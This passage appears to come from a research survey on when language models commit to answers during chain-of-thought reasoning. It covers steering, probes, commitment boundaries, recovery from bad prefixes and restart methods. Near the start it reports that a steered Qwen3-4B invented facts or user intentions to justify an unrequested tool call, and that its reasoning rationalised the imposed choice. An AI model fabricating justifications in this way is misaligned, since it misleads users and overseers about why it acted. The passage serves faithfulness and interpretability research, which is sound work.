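A direction of similar size taken from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no decisions, so the effect was specific to tool calls. In one case, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" when the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B explained that it could not play music, but with steering it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100. Two other language models judged how steering had changed the reasoning. They agreed on 58 of the When2Call cases in which steering had induced Qwen3-4B to call a tool, and in 53 of those they found that it had invented facts or user intentions to justify the call.

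The experiment shows that a chain of thought can rationalise a choice that researchers have imposed, but not that the choice was already fixed when the reasoning began. The steering direction came from activations before the reasoning, but the researchers applied it throughout the reasoning and the final action, so it could have influenced the decision at any point. When they turned Qwen3-4B's reasoning off, the same steering induced a tool call in 29% of the When2Call cases, compared with 62% when the model reasoned. This suggests that much of the effect built up during the reasoning.

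In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) looked for what they call pre-committed answers. They gave five fairly small models, none trained specifically as reasoning models, four kinds of yes-or-no question: whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether a conclusion follows from its premises, whether an action is socially acceptable, and whether a sentence about sport is plausible. Probes trained to predict a model's answer from its activations just before the chain of thought mostly scored above 0.9. They scored only between 0.69 and 0.88 on logical deduction, where reasoning improved accuracy most, raising one model's score from 65% to 90%.

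A strong push in any direction can damage a model's reasoning, and a model reduced to guessing would change about half its answers to yes-or-no questions. Cox and colleagues therefore compared pushes along the probe's direction with equally strong pushes in random directions. The probe's direction flipped more answers in all five models. One steered model falsely stated that Lionel Messi was a basketball player and drew the conclusion that would follow. Another correctly stated that limes were the cheapest fruit, then labeled that same claim implausible. In the second case, the push seems to have changed the answer without changing the reasoning.

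Steering had little success on GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model. Its answers were harder to predict in advance except on anachronisms, and even there steering changed them barely more often than a random push did. Cox and colleagues suggest that reasoning models work out more of the answer in the chain of thought. The steering method may also not suit this model, which sends each token through only some of its components. Esakkiraja and colleagues left it out of their steering experiments because they thought its design required a different technique.

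### Asking for an answer partway through

Researchers can also track how the model's answer develops. They cut off a finished chain of thought after each sentence in turn, add a marker that ends the reasoning and a phrase that prompts for an answer, and record the model's response. This shows what the model would have answered at each point.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, applied this method to three reasoning models on problems in mathematics, logic and science. Let *p*ᵢ be the model's confidence in its most likely answer after *i* sentences. The commitment boundary is the sentence *i* with the largest increase,

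Δᵢ = *p*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ₋₁.

If confidence starts at 0.30 and is 0.35, 0.32, 0.85, 0.88 and 0.90 after each of the next five sentences, the boundary is the third sentence, where confidence rises by 0.53.

Every chain of thought has a largest increase in confidence, so placing the boundary there does not guarantee that the model decided at that point. Scalena and colleagues found that the increase was usually abrupt. In 3,119 chains from GPT-OSS-20B, it was typically 4.6 times the second largest. After the boundary, confidence stayed above the midpoint between its initial and final levels in every chain they examined. The boundary's position depended mainly on the model, coming after 13% to 23% of the tokens for a Gemma model and 43% to 68% for GPT-OSS-20B. These figures apply to problems where reasoning helped, because the researchers left out those the model could solve without it.

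Much of the text after the boundary consisted of hedging and rechecking. Scalena and colleagues tested whether this text affected the answer by altering some of the numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning on competition mathematics. The table shows how often the model kept its original answer.

| Numbers altered | Before the boundary | After the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

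The earlier text clearly matters more, but the later text also affects the answer. When Scalena and colleagues altered half of the numbers in the later text, 28% of the answers changed. Their description of it as "epiphenomenal", meaning that it accompanies the answer without influencing it, is therefore too strong. The comparison is also biased towards their conclusion, because when they altered the earlier text they removed everything after the boundary, including any rechecking that might have caught the errors.

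Models sometimes gave a confident answer before the boundary and later replaced it. Chains with these intermediate guesses averaged 688 tokens, compared with 306 for chains without them. A confident answer halfway through a chain may therefore be only an intermediate guess, and the researchers can tell whether it was only once the chain is complete.

Researchers trained probes to recognise the final answer while the model was still reasoning, and stopped the model when a probe detected that it had committed to an answer. This shortened the reasoning by up to 55%, which the Gemma model reached on one set of mathematics problems. On those problems, the probe fired too early in 16% of chains and missed the point of commitment in 25%. In another test, settings that saved 39% of the tokens kept 89% of the accuracy of full reasoning, and more cautious settings saved 26% and kept 98%.

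#### How often the answer changes

In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) counted how often a model changed its answer instead of looking for the largest rise in confidence. Qwen3-4B changed its answer on 32% of questions and wrote an average of 760 tokens after the last change. Many times, the model returned to its earlier answer within three sentences, so they also did a separate count of changes that lasted for several sentences. The table shows these lasting changes for Qwen3-4B.

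| Task | Questions with no lasting change | Average number of lasting changes |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a tool | 98.8% | 0.02 |
| Multiple choice | 67.0% | 0.61 |
| Writing a search query | 63.0% | 0.41 |
| Giving a numerical answer | 23.5% | 1.64 |

The average of 32% depends heavily on the mix of tasks. Models seldom change their choice of tool, but they usually change a numerical answer at least once, so Esakkiraja and colleagues' findings on tool calls may not apply to problems that require calculation. The result for tools is stronger evidence of an early choice than a probe's prediction, because it compares what the model does with and without reasoning.

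Asking the model for an answer is an intervention, and Scalena and colleagues acknowledge that the model might have gone on deliberating without it. The method measures which answer the model would give if it had to stop. They did not test it on agents that use tools over many steps, where there may be no single final answer.

#### Errors that settle early

Pan, Xu and Shen (2026), in *The Image Still Has a Say*, examined multiple-choice questions about images that the model Qwen2.5-VL-7B had answered wrongly. They scored each option before the reasoning began and after each quarter of it. In 33.8% of the errors, the wrong option had taken the lead by the midpoint and kept it at every later check. On average, the correct option scored slightly higher before the reasoning, at 0.285 against 0.268. A quarter of the way through, the wrong option led by 0.285 to 0.266, and it stayed ahead.

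Pan and colleagues then replaced the image with a blank, blurred or unrelated one and kept the written reasoning the same. By the end of the reasoning, the original image raised the correct option's score by 0.074 compared with the replacements, and the wrong option's by only 0.015. The image still favoured the correct answer, but the written reasoning outweighed it. This is better evidence of rigidity than an early answer alone, because it shows that contrary evidence was available and had some effect on the model.

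The 33.8% covers only wrong answers, so it does not show whether early settling is a warning sign. Suppose a model gets 700 of 1,000 questions right, and 101 of its 300 wrong answers settle by the midpoint. If 420 of the right answers also settle by then, only 19% of the early answers are wrong, compared with 30% of all answers, so settling early would be a sign that the model is right. If only 70 do, 59% of the early answers are wrong, and settling early would be a warning sign.

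### Comparing repeated runs

Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, measured commitment across several runs of an agent on the same question. They used a ReAct agent built on Llama-3.1-70B, which searches for and retrieves documents, then answers. The agent attempted each of 100 questions 10 times. The questions came from HotpotQA and may require facts from several documents. The runs differed because the model sampled tokens randomly.

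Let **h**ᵢ be the activations at the end of a given step in run *i*. With *n* runs, Mehta and Datta's measure is the average cosine similarity over all pairs,

Sim = [2 / *n*(*n* − 1)] × Σ cos(**h**ᵢ, **h**ⱼ), summed over *i* < *j*.

The cosine of two lists of numbers is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Ten runs give 45 pairs to compare. A high average cosine across these pairs means that the agent has reached similar internal states each time, which Mehta and Datta call representational commitment.

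Mehta and Datta compared how similar each question's activations were with how much the number of steps varied between runs, relative to its average. For the 94 questions with enough data at step 4, the correlation was −0.35, so questions with more similar activations tended to have less variable runs. This accounts for about 12% of the variation. They found the correlation by searching 55 combinations of step and layer, but it remained significant after they corrected for this search, and similar correlations appeared in two other models. With the same Llama model on a different set of questions, the strongest correlation was −0.83, at step 3.

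Shared evidence explains much of the HotpotQA result. The activations at step 4 depend on everything in the agent's context, including the documents it has retrieved. If ten runs have found the same documents, their activations and later behaviour are likely to be similar, even if none of the runs had already settled on a plan. Overlap in the retrieved text predicted stable behaviour better than the activations did, with a correlation of −0.63. After Mehta and Datta controlled for this overlap, the correlation for activations was 0.09, too small to distinguish from zero.

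The correlation was −0.57 on easy questions but −0.02 on hard ones, so the measure is least useful on the questions where an agent is most likely to need help.

Similarity also does not separate right answers from wrong ones. It averaged 0.903 on the 62 questions the agent usually answered correctly and 0.932 on the 21 where it was usually wrong but mostly gave the same answer. The difference could easily be chance. Mehta and Datta conclude that the measure detects stability and cannot by itself show that an agent committed too soon. Because it compares separate runs, it also does not show when a single run settles on an answer.

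The measure may still help developers decide where to use more computation. Mehta and Datta used activations from three unfinished runs to predict which questions would produce variable behaviour, with an AUROC of 0.81. They also told the agent at step 3 to commit to a reasoning strategy. Behaviour varied 28% less than with a neutral instruction of the same length, but not significantly less than with no added instruction. The instruction to commit did not improve accuracy, which was 90.8% with it and 92.3% with no added instruction.

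### Comparing stopping with continuing

None of these methods measures whether more reasoning would do any good. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, compare two probabilities at the same point *t* in a chain of thought. The probability that the model's answer is correct if it stops now is π*ₜ*, which they call its commitment. The probability that its final answer will be correct if it continues is Φ*ₜ*, which they call its verdict. Stopping changes the expected accuracy by

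π*ₜ* − Φ*ₜ*.

Suppose two chains of thought each have a 50% chance of ending with the right answer, but the current answer has a 75% chance of being right in the first and a 25% chance in the second. Stopping now would raise the chance of a right answer by 25 percentage points in the first and lower it by 25 in the second. A probe that predicts only whether the final answer will be right would give both chains the same score, so it can't be used to choose which one to stop.

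Following that prediction over time does not help either. An accurate forecast already includes the expected effect of further reasoning, so its expected next value equals its current value. The forecast can stay at 50% while the current answer gets better or worse. To decide whether to continue, a system has to compare Φ*ₜ with π*ₜ and subtract a penalty for the time and compute that extra reasoning would take. This is Russell and Wefald's value of computation applied to a chain of thought.

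Zhou and colleagues estimated the effect of further reasoning from 379 points at which a small reasoning model, if stopped, would have answered a mathematics problem correctly. They let the model finish its reasoning four times from each point. Continuing reduced accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average, but in 348 cases all four continuations kept the correct answer. The losses were concentrated in a few problems. At 12 points, the original chain of reasoning had gone on to lose the correct answer, and new continuations from those points kept it only 48% of the time, compared with 98% at the others.

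Every case behind the 3.6 points began with a correct answer, so further reasoning could only lower accuracy. The figure therefore measures how often reasoning spoils a correct answer, not the overall effect of reasoning longer. Zhou and colleagues also followed chains that were still running between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. Over that range, further reasoning raised accuracy by 8.5 points in the small model and 20.0 in a larger one.

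Accuracy among the unfinished chains nevertheless fell over the same period, because easy problems tend to finish early and leave a growing share of hard ones. This shift lowered accuracy by 16.8 points in the small model and 24.4 in the larger one, more than cancelling the gains. A graph of accuracy against length can therefore make further reasoning look harmful even when it is improving the answers.

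Even a rule that used the correct answers to stop each chain at the best moment would have raised accuracy by only 1.8 points in the smaller model and 2.5 in the larger. None of the practical stopping rules that Zhou and colleagues tried improved accuracy while using fewer tokens. In these models, stopping early mainly saves computation. The comparison also requires known answers and repeated continuations, so it is easier to use in research than in a working agent.

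### Why a readable answer may not be settled

Researchers can read a model's answer early by using a probe or by cutting its reasoning short. Neither method shows how the model would respond to a reason to change, so the early answer may be a provisional preference that the model would drop after more thought.

Zhou and colleagues provide direct evidence that a model's immediate answer can reflect the last sentence in its context rather than the answer it will finish with. At 90 points where the model had a correct answer, they inserted a sentence into its reasoning that claimed to have found an error and gave a wrong answer. When they asked for an answer immediately, the model was right only 32.2% of the time and usually repeated the inserted answer. When they let it continue reasoning, it finished with the right answer 93.6% of the time, almost the same as the 94.4% without the inserted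 sentence. Recovery from one inserted sentence does not show that a model can recover from a long stretch of wrong reasoning at the start.

Cox and colleagues' results on anachronisms also support the objection. Their probes predicted the models' answers almost perfectly, with scores of at least 0.988. When the researchers replaced the reasoning with dots, only 2% to 14% of the answers changed, which suggests that the models did not need it. But when they replaced it with similar reasoning that implied the opposite conclusion, 52% to 78% changed, so these answers were among the easiest to change even though they were the most predictable. Cox and colleagues call such answers "held defeasibly", meaning that contrary reasoning can overturn them.

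A model may also contain information that researchers can read but cannot use to control its output. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, studied the carried digit in addition, such as the 1 carried when adding 7 and 5. Probes could read the carry from the activations of two versions of a model from different stages of training. Dalton then tried, without reliable success, to make each version continue as though the carry had been different. A learned method of swapping part of the activations between problems produced the predicted answer in 1.6% of 64 cases for one version and 12.5% for the other. Replacing the activations directly failed in all of another 64 cases. Dalton notes that the interventions may have targeted the wrong place. The results are also weaker evidence about final decisions, because a carry is an intermediate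 step.

Some experimental models reason through a series of internal states instead of written sentences. In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) found that these models could show a preference for an answer before their internal states had settled. Setting a single state to zero could still change the final answer, and sometimes the state that changed it most often was in the middle of the series. Li and colleagues conclude that an early signal of a decision need not mean an early commitment. Their models used only six internal states, and it is unclear how far the finding extends to written reasoning.

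Scalena and colleagues found that the answer almost always remained stable after the commitment boundary. This is some evidence that the model would resist changing its answer, but the answer may have remained stable only because nothing the model wrote afterwards gave it a reason to change.

#### A test for a settled answer

A better test would give the model a reason to change its answer and then let it finish reasoning:

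1. Select points at which a probe or a series of early answers indicates that the model has decided, and comparable points at which it appears undecided.
2. Where the current answer is wrong, insert a valid correction. Where it is right, insert a misleading one of similar length and style.
3. At matched points, insert neutral text of the same length, to measure how often the answer changes anyway.
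4. Let the model finish, and record its final answer.

If a measurement detects commitment, the answers it marks as settled should be harder to change than other answers to equally difficult questions. Distinguishing commitment from good judgement requires testing valid corrections as well as misleading ones. A model that rejects a misleading correction may have checked it, but a committed model would also reject a valid one. Zhou and colleagues tested only false hints, so their experiment shows that the model can return to a right answer but not whether it would abandon a wrong one.

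In steering experiments, the push could act directly on the words of the model's final answer. Cox and colleagues propose ruling this out by stopping the push before the model states that answer. To find out whether the early state determines the choice, researchers would also have to apply the push only before the reasoning begins, and compare its effect with that of random pushes of the same size. If the choice still flipped and the reasoning that followed supported the new choice throughout, that would be good evidence of an early decision. This evidence would apply only to the model's answer, not to its actions, since an agent can reach one conclusion and act on another.

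### When settling early is reasonable

An agent that has enough information to choose well gains nothing by postponing the choice. When Datta and colleagues used a probe to stop Qwen3-4B once its answer seemed stable, they saved 500 tokens per question and lost less than 2% in accuracy. Stopping early made almost no difference to which tool the model chose. Under Russell and Wefald's formula, the skipped reasoning has a negative value.

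Settling early is therefore not an error in itself, even when the answer is wrong. A model that lacks a fact or cannot solve the problem may settle on a wrong answer at once and do no better after another thousand tokens. The same is true of the delivery robot if it has no evidence that the door is locked or cannot find the detour. Early settling is premature commitment only when it prevents a worthwhile revision that the model could have made.

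Pan and colleagues come close to showing that a model settled too soon when it made some of its errors. They left the written reasoning unchanged and shifted some of the model's attention from the text to relevant parts of the image as it gave its final answer. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this corrected 7.2% to 17.8% of the wrong answers, depending on the test, and made 1.4% to 3.4% of the right ones wrong. In the corrected cases, the model could reach the right answer from the image it already had. For the remaining errors, the experiment does not show whether the model had settled too soon or could not interpret the image.

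## Why a wrong start is hard to leave

A language model that has taken a wrong turn sometimes writes that it was mistaken and begins again, but the mistaken steps stay in the prefix and continue to influence what follows. The longer the model follows the mistake, the more of the text supports it. The model also writes one step at a time, and a step that looks good now can cause problems much later. Researchers have measured how far a bad beginning lowers accuracy and tried several ways of helping models recover. Their results also show how much models gain from good beginnings, so making a model readier to abandon its reasoning risks losing some of those gains.

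### When a model's own text counts as evidence

A made-up example shows how a wrong hypothesis could survive good evidence against it. Suppose a model slightly favours the wrong one of two hypotheses, at odds of 1.5 to 1, or 60%. It adopts that hypothesis and writes three steps that follow from it. The steps are not evidence, because the model would have written them whether or not the hypothesis was true. If the model nevertheless doubles its odds after each step, the odds rise to 1.5 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 12 to 1, or 92%.

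The model then observes something that is four times as likely if the hypothesis is false. This cuts the odds to 3:1, so the wrong hypothesis still has a 75% probability. Without the three self-written steps, the same observation would have cut the odds from 1.5:1 to 0.375:1, a probability of 27%.

In general, starting odds of *o*, *k* steps that each multiply the odds by *s*, and contrary evidence worth a factor of *e* give final odds of

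*o* × *s*ᵏ / *e*.

With the numbers above, two steps are enough to keep the wrong hypothesis ahead. If each step counted for only 1.2, six would be needed. If the model gave its own steps no weight, *s* would be 1 and the number of steps would not matter. A language model doesn't have to store odds in this form, but the calculation shows how a system could respond to contrary evidence and still end up wrong. Pan and colleagues saw this pattern when the image favoured the correct answer but the written reasoning outweighed it.

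### The hypothesis lock-in model

Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, propose a stricter account, the hypothesis lock-in model. A language model first samples an initial hypothesis, *h*₀. It then writes a chain of thought in which every token depends on *h*₀ and the earlier tokens, and finally gives an answer and a confidence level. Hiremath and Hiremath assume that confidence rises with the share of the text that agrees with *h*₀, and that only *h*₀ determines whether the answer is right. Under these assumptions, further reasoning raises confidence without changing accuracy.

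The second assumption is too strong. If *h*₀ fixed the answer, a model would never change its answer partway through, but Datta and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B usually did on numerical questions. Zhou and colleagues found that a model usually recovered from a false hint if it could keep reasoning. Hiremath and Hiremath themselves acknowledge that real models can revise their first hypothesis.

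The paper's own experiment also fits the model poorly. Llama-3.1-8B answered 47 trick questions after varying amounts of reasoning. Its accuracy was 46.1% with no reasoning, 73.2% with a few sentences, 65.3% with a step-by-step solution and 73.9% when the prompt asked for several approaches and a check. Average confidence exceeded accuracy by 49 percentage points with no reasoning and by about 25 with the most reasoning. Overconfidence therefore roughly halved, whereas lock-in would have increased it. One result does look like lock-in, because Llama gave the same wrong answer to a logic question, with full confidence, both without reasoning and after a few sentences.

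The experiment is weak evidence in either direction. Hiremath and Hiremath could score only 42% of the responses they collected. They also report calibration errors between 0.015 and 0.104. By their formula, the calibration error cannot be smaller than the overall gap between confidence and accuracy, so these values are impossible if they come from the same responses as the reported confidence gaps.

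A wrong hypothesis therefore seems to make the right answer less likely without ruling it out. Researchers have tried to measure this effect by giving models bad beginnings and letting them continue.

### Forced bad beginnings

*Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models* (2025) tested how a wrong start affects reasoning models, using problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for school students. Several models each made 32 attempts at every one of the 30 problems from 2024. For each model, the researchers picked ten problems that it sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, took one wrong response to each, and kept the first 15%. The model then continued each of these beginnings 16 times. Accuracy was nearly 20 percentage points lower than when the models started from the problem alone, an effect the researchers named the prefix dominance trap.

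Neither a lack of information nor a lack of ability explains the drop well, because the problem statement contained everything the model needed and the model had already solved each problem at least once. A model that always noticed a bad start and began again would have shown no drop if it had enough tokens left.

But the drop does not show that models hold on to mistakes more tightly than to sound reasoning. Suppose half of a model's beginnings have a 75% chance of leading to the right answer and the other half have a 25% chance. Its overall accuracy is 50%. Three-quarters of its wrong responses come from the weaker beginnings, so continuing from the beginnings of wrong responses succeeds 37.5% of the time on average, a drop of 12.5 points. Continuing from the beginnings of right responses succeeds 62.5% of the time on average, so the same dependence on the beginning that causes the drop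 also causes an equal gain.

#### Sharing summaries between attempts

The remedy in *Learning from Peers* is to run several attempts at a problem in parallel and give each one some text that did not come from its own prefix. Every few thousand tokens, each attempt produces a summary of at most 256 tokens, and the software passes it to some of the others. With this exchange, the gap caused by bad beginnings fell from 19.88 to 7.81 points in a 14-billion-parameter model.

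Sharing summaries helped even when every attempt started badly. In a separate test on ten problems, the researchers started all 16 attempts with 30% of a wrong response. Accuracy was 28.75% when the attempts ran separately and 41.88% when they shared summaries. Apparently, attempts that go wrong in different ways can still correct one another. This would also explain why summaries from the least similar attempts generally helped more than those from the most similar ones. Passing on more than four summaries at a time did not help further.

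Timing mattered too. The researchers counted how often an attempt that disagreed with its peers changed course after reading their summaries. This happened in 13% of all cases at 4,000 tokens, 18% at 8,000 and 6% at 24,000, while cases where the attempt kept disagreeing became more common. Attempts may become harder to influence as their own text accumulates. But attempts still running at 24,000 tokens are also likely to be on harder problems, where peers are less likely to produce a useful summary.

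### How soon recovery becomes difficult

A wrong start becomes hard to leave only after the first few words. Ji, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The First Few Tokens Are All You Need*, cut right and wrong solutions at various points and had the model continue each one 32 times. When the cut came after four tokens, a mathematics model succeeded 85.7% of the time from the start of a right solution and 86.1% from the start of a wrong one. The two rates stayed similar for the first 16 tokens, which typically restate the problem or set it up. With later cuts, the success rate rose for right solutions and fell for wrong ones.

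*Re²* (2026) found that for most wrong responses, accuracy had dropped significantly by the time the model had written a fifth of the solution, and it dropped further as the prefix grew. In *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026), researchers took ten prefixes from each of several failed attempts by Qwen3-4B at AIME problems. The success rate was high from early prefixes, then dropped sharply and stayed low. Recovery becomes unlikely at this drop, which is different from the commitment boundary, the point where the model's current answer stops changing.

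A model that fails after receiving most of a wrong solution may be copying an answer already stated there. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) tested two small models with worked solutions in which the reasoning and the final answer line could each be right or wrong. The models were correct 95% and 98.7% of the time when only the answer line was right, but 40% and 35.3% of the time when only the reasoning was right. The first 15% of a solution is less likely to contain an answer to copy.

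### Cutting out the mistake

If the prefix causes the error, software can delete part of it and have the model continue from what remains. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought*, looked for the best place to cut. They define a thinking trap as a wrong assumption, unjustified leap or improper simplification that restricts the reasoning after it and is not undone by later checking. A language model judge found traps in 89% of 484 wrong solutions to difficult mathematics problems. The share ranged from 93% for the smallest of four models to 80% for the largest.

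The 89% does not mean that the models could have solved 89% of those problems by reconsidering. Almost any wrong solution contains an earliest serious mistake, and the judge was instructed to find exactly one, although it could also report none. Chen and colleagues' training data cannot be used to check the figure, because they removed wrong solutions in which the judge had found no trap.

The comparison of cutting points is more informative. The table shows how often the model reached the right answer when it continued from each point.

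| Model | Cut before the trap | Cut at a later attempt to check or rethink | Cut at a random point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 13.9% | 9.5% | 4.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-8B | 16.5% | 10.4% | 7.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 17.5% | 6.7% | 4.3% |

Removing the mistake works better than keeping it and letting the model check its work again. Even with the mistake removed, more than 80% of the continuations failed. On problems this hard, the model often repeats the mistake, makes a different one, or cannot find the solution at all.

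Early traps were also easier to escape than late ones. About 44% of traps came in the first fifth of the reasoning. Continuations after these traps reached the right answer 16% to 20% of the time, compared with 10% to 11% for traps in the last fifth. Chen and colleagues suggest that an early mistake leaves more room to correct it before the final answer.

#### Deciding when to restart

When a system is in use, the right answer isn't available to help locate the trap, so Chen and colleagues trained a small model to predict, from unfinished reasoning, where the trap is and the chance of escaping it without help. If the predicted chance is at least 60%, their software leaves the reasoning alone. Otherwise, it cuts the reasoning off before the predicted trap and restarts. When the chance is 10% or less, it also makes the sampling more random or adds an instruction to rethink the problem from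 scratch.

Across five benchmarks, this raised the 8B model's average accuracy to 69.1%, from an average of 64.5% over four ordinary attempts. The 4B and 20B models gained less than 2 points each, and the 120B model lost 1.4 points. The method used 31% more tokens overall, so some of the gain may come from extra computation.

On four of the benchmarks, the 20B model averaged 73.9% with selective restarts, about 71.5% with none, and 69.1% when restarted at every trap the software detected. A restart discards sound work along with the mistake, and a strong model has more sound work to lose. Developers can also clear the history of an agent that has already acted, but this does not undo its actions.

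#### Beginning differently

Restarting helps little if the model makes the same wrong choice again. Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, trace part of this problem to training data that shows which path succeeded at what they call a fork in the road, but doesn't explain why anyone chose it.

To isolate the effect, researchers trained small models to find a path through a graph that branches at the start. When the solutions ran from the start to the target, the models had to pick a branch, and the solutions didn't explain the choice. With more training, the models became highly confident in their branch whether it was right or wrong. Their accuracy on a single attempt rose, but their chance of succeeding at least once in many attempts rose and then fell. When the same solutions ran backwards from the target, the models had no branch to pick, and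 this fall did not occur.

Nguyen and colleagues reduced the loss of range in school-level mathematics by showing models two ways to solve each problem, one in words and one in code. Giving half the problems a solution in words and the other half a solution in code worked less well, although the overall mix was the same. After training, forcing more variety in the first tokens recovered some of the lost range, which makes a restart more likely to produce a new approach.

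### Training on failed beginnings

Training can also teach a model to recover by itself. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems, and training reinforces the attempts that earn a reward, here given for a right answer. A model learns little from a problem it almost always solves, because nearly every attempt earns the same reward. If *p* is the chance of success, the strength of the learning signal scales with √(*p*(1 − *p*)), which is 0.22 at *p* = 0.95 and 0.5 at *p* = 0.5.

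In *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) took problems that a model nearly always solves and made them useful for training again by starting the model partway through a failed attempt. They chose 2,147 problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model had solved in 121 to 127 of 128 attempts. For each problem, they took one failed attempt and cut it where the chance of recovery was closest to 50%. The model then trained on continuing from that point.

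Training on problems that included failed beginnings raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 40.6% to 44.5%. Training on the same problems without the failed beginnings raised it to only 40.7%, while training on an equal number of new medium-difficulty problems raised it to 44.0%.

Kim and colleagues then tested recovery on 131 problems by giving each model part of a wrong or a correct solution. These were the results when the models were given the first 30% of a solution.

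| Model | No prefix | Wrong prefix | Correct prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50.3% | 38.3% | 70.3% |
| Trained on medium-difficulty problems | 53.1% | 36.2% | 72.2% |
| Trained on failed beginnings | 53.4% | 46.9% | 65.5% |

Training on medium-difficulty problems made the model better overall but no better at recovering from a wrong prefix. Training on failed beginnings almost halved the drop that a wrong prefix caused. It also reduced the benefit of a correct prefix from 20 points to 12, so the model had become less dependent on its prefix, whether right or wrong.

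Based on the figures in the table, the model trained on failed beginnings does better than the original only if more than about 36% of the beginnings are wrong. This estimate is rough because each model continued its own earlier solutions, so the two models were given different beginnings. Kim and colleagues tested only one small model, and only on mathematics.

A model can recover from a wrong start without discarding everything. *DenoiseRL* (2026), which also trains models to continue from flawed prefixes, gives an example where the prefix contains a wrong probability calculation. The trained model kept the facts of the problem and switched to counting the possible outcomes. This resembles plan repair more than replanning, and it avoids some of the waste of a full restart.

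### Choosing the best-looking next step

A wrong start can also come from choosing the step that looks best at the time. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with agents that answer questions by moving through a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts. Every question had a valid path to its answer, and each move had a predictable result. The researchers built in traps, first moves that had a high immediate score but led to a poor part of the graph.

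The paper that introduces FLARE compares four ways of choosing a move. A greedy agent takes the move with the best immediate score. Beam search keeps several of the best-scoring partial paths. Lookahead simulates a few moves before choosing. FLARE simulates many possible paths, uses the outcomes to revise the value of the first move, takes one move, and then searches again.

| Measure | Greedy | Beam search | Lookahead | FLARE |
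|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the trap first | 55.6% | 71.9% | 23.6% | 17.8% |
| Average step of the first error | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Recovered after the first error | 5.4% | 11.4% | 22.4% | 29.7% |

Beam search considered more paths but still fell into the traps, because it ranked paths by their immediate scores. When Wang and colleagues forced every agent to make the right first move, the methods performed equally well, but all of them failed when forced into the trap. After that move, the agents may have failed more because they had no way back than because they didn't reconsider, so looking ahead helped mainly by keeping them out of the trap.

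Wang and colleagues also prove that greedy choice can be arbitrarily bad. If an agent's score ranks action *a* above action *b* regardless of what follows, the agent will choose *a* even in an environment where *a* leads to no reward, however large the reward from *b*. Beam search fails in the same way if enough dead ends score better than the right move.

The proofs assume a score that need not reflect later consequences, but a language model can learn about those consequences in training. On household tasks in ALFWorld, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason before acting succeeded 77.4% of the time, compared with 77.8% for FLARE and 61.3% for an ordinary ReAct agent. Training can therefore sometimes account for later consequences nearly as well as explicit search does. A tree search that carried out its whole plan before searching again succeeded 73.5% of the time, which suggests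 that FLARE also gains from committing to only one move at a time.

### Giving up too soon

Models also abandon good lines of reasoning too early. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025) named this fault "underthinking". One solution by the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview contained 25 separate lines of thought. The models in the study switched thoughts more often on harder problems and in wrong answers. This does not prove that switching caused the errors, since a hard problem can cause both.

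*Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) tested this more directly by placing a correct conclusion, with all the reasoning it needed, at the start of a model's chain of thought. The model still did not always finish with the right answer, and sometimes turned away from the conclusion with words such as "alternatively". When the starting conclusion was wrong, accuracy fell substantially, so a model can also hold on to a wrong start.

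*SmartSwitch* (2025) distinguishes hasty switching from switching in general, since a model has to leave a line of reasoning that proves unworkable. *SteadyThought* (2026) trains models to stay with promising lines by comparing better and worse continuations at the points where they might switch. Training on failed beginnings teaches nearly the opposite habit, leaving a line that started badly. If the model cannot tell a promising line from a bad one, either kind of training could worsen the fault that the other is meant to correct.

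Telling a model to doubt itself carries the same risk as having software restart it at every suspected trap, which made the 20B model do worse. The model may abandon more wrong lines of reasoning, but also more right ones. In *Learning from Peers*, sharing summaries made QwQ-32B more accurate, even though it used 16.4% fewer of the phrases that usually mark a sudden change of mind. Unlike a general instruction to doubt, the summaries gave it specific alternatives to check.

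## Past investment as a reason to continue

An agent may also put more into a failing plan because of what it has already put in, which is called escalation of commitment. Money, time or effort that nobody can get back is a sunk cost. The standard view in economics is that sunk costs should not influence a choice, but people often let them. Brian's *Sunk Costs* (2004), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, gives the example of the Red Sox, a baseball team that kept playing Tony Clark long after he had shown that he would not justify his $5 million salary. Language models sometimes behave as though they were escalating commitment, but so far other explanations fit the experiments at least as well.

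### Why past costs are supposed to be irrelevant

The usual argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Nothing the agent can do now will change what it has already spent.
2. A reason to prefer one option to another has to be a difference in what the options will bring.
3. What the agent has already spent is therefore no reason to prefer either option.

Steele (1996) explains how the rule follows from opportunity cost. The cost of an action is the benefits the agent gives up by not taking the next best option, and those benefits all lie in the future.

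Suppose the delivery robot has walked 40 steps, has 10 left on its route, and would need 16 to finish by a detour. It will walk 50 steps in total if it continues and 56 if it takes the detour. If it had already walked 400 steps, the totals would be 410 and 416, which also differ by 6.

Under this argument, past effort still matters when it has reduced the work that remains, as it did when the robot walked closer to the door, because the remaining work lies in the future.

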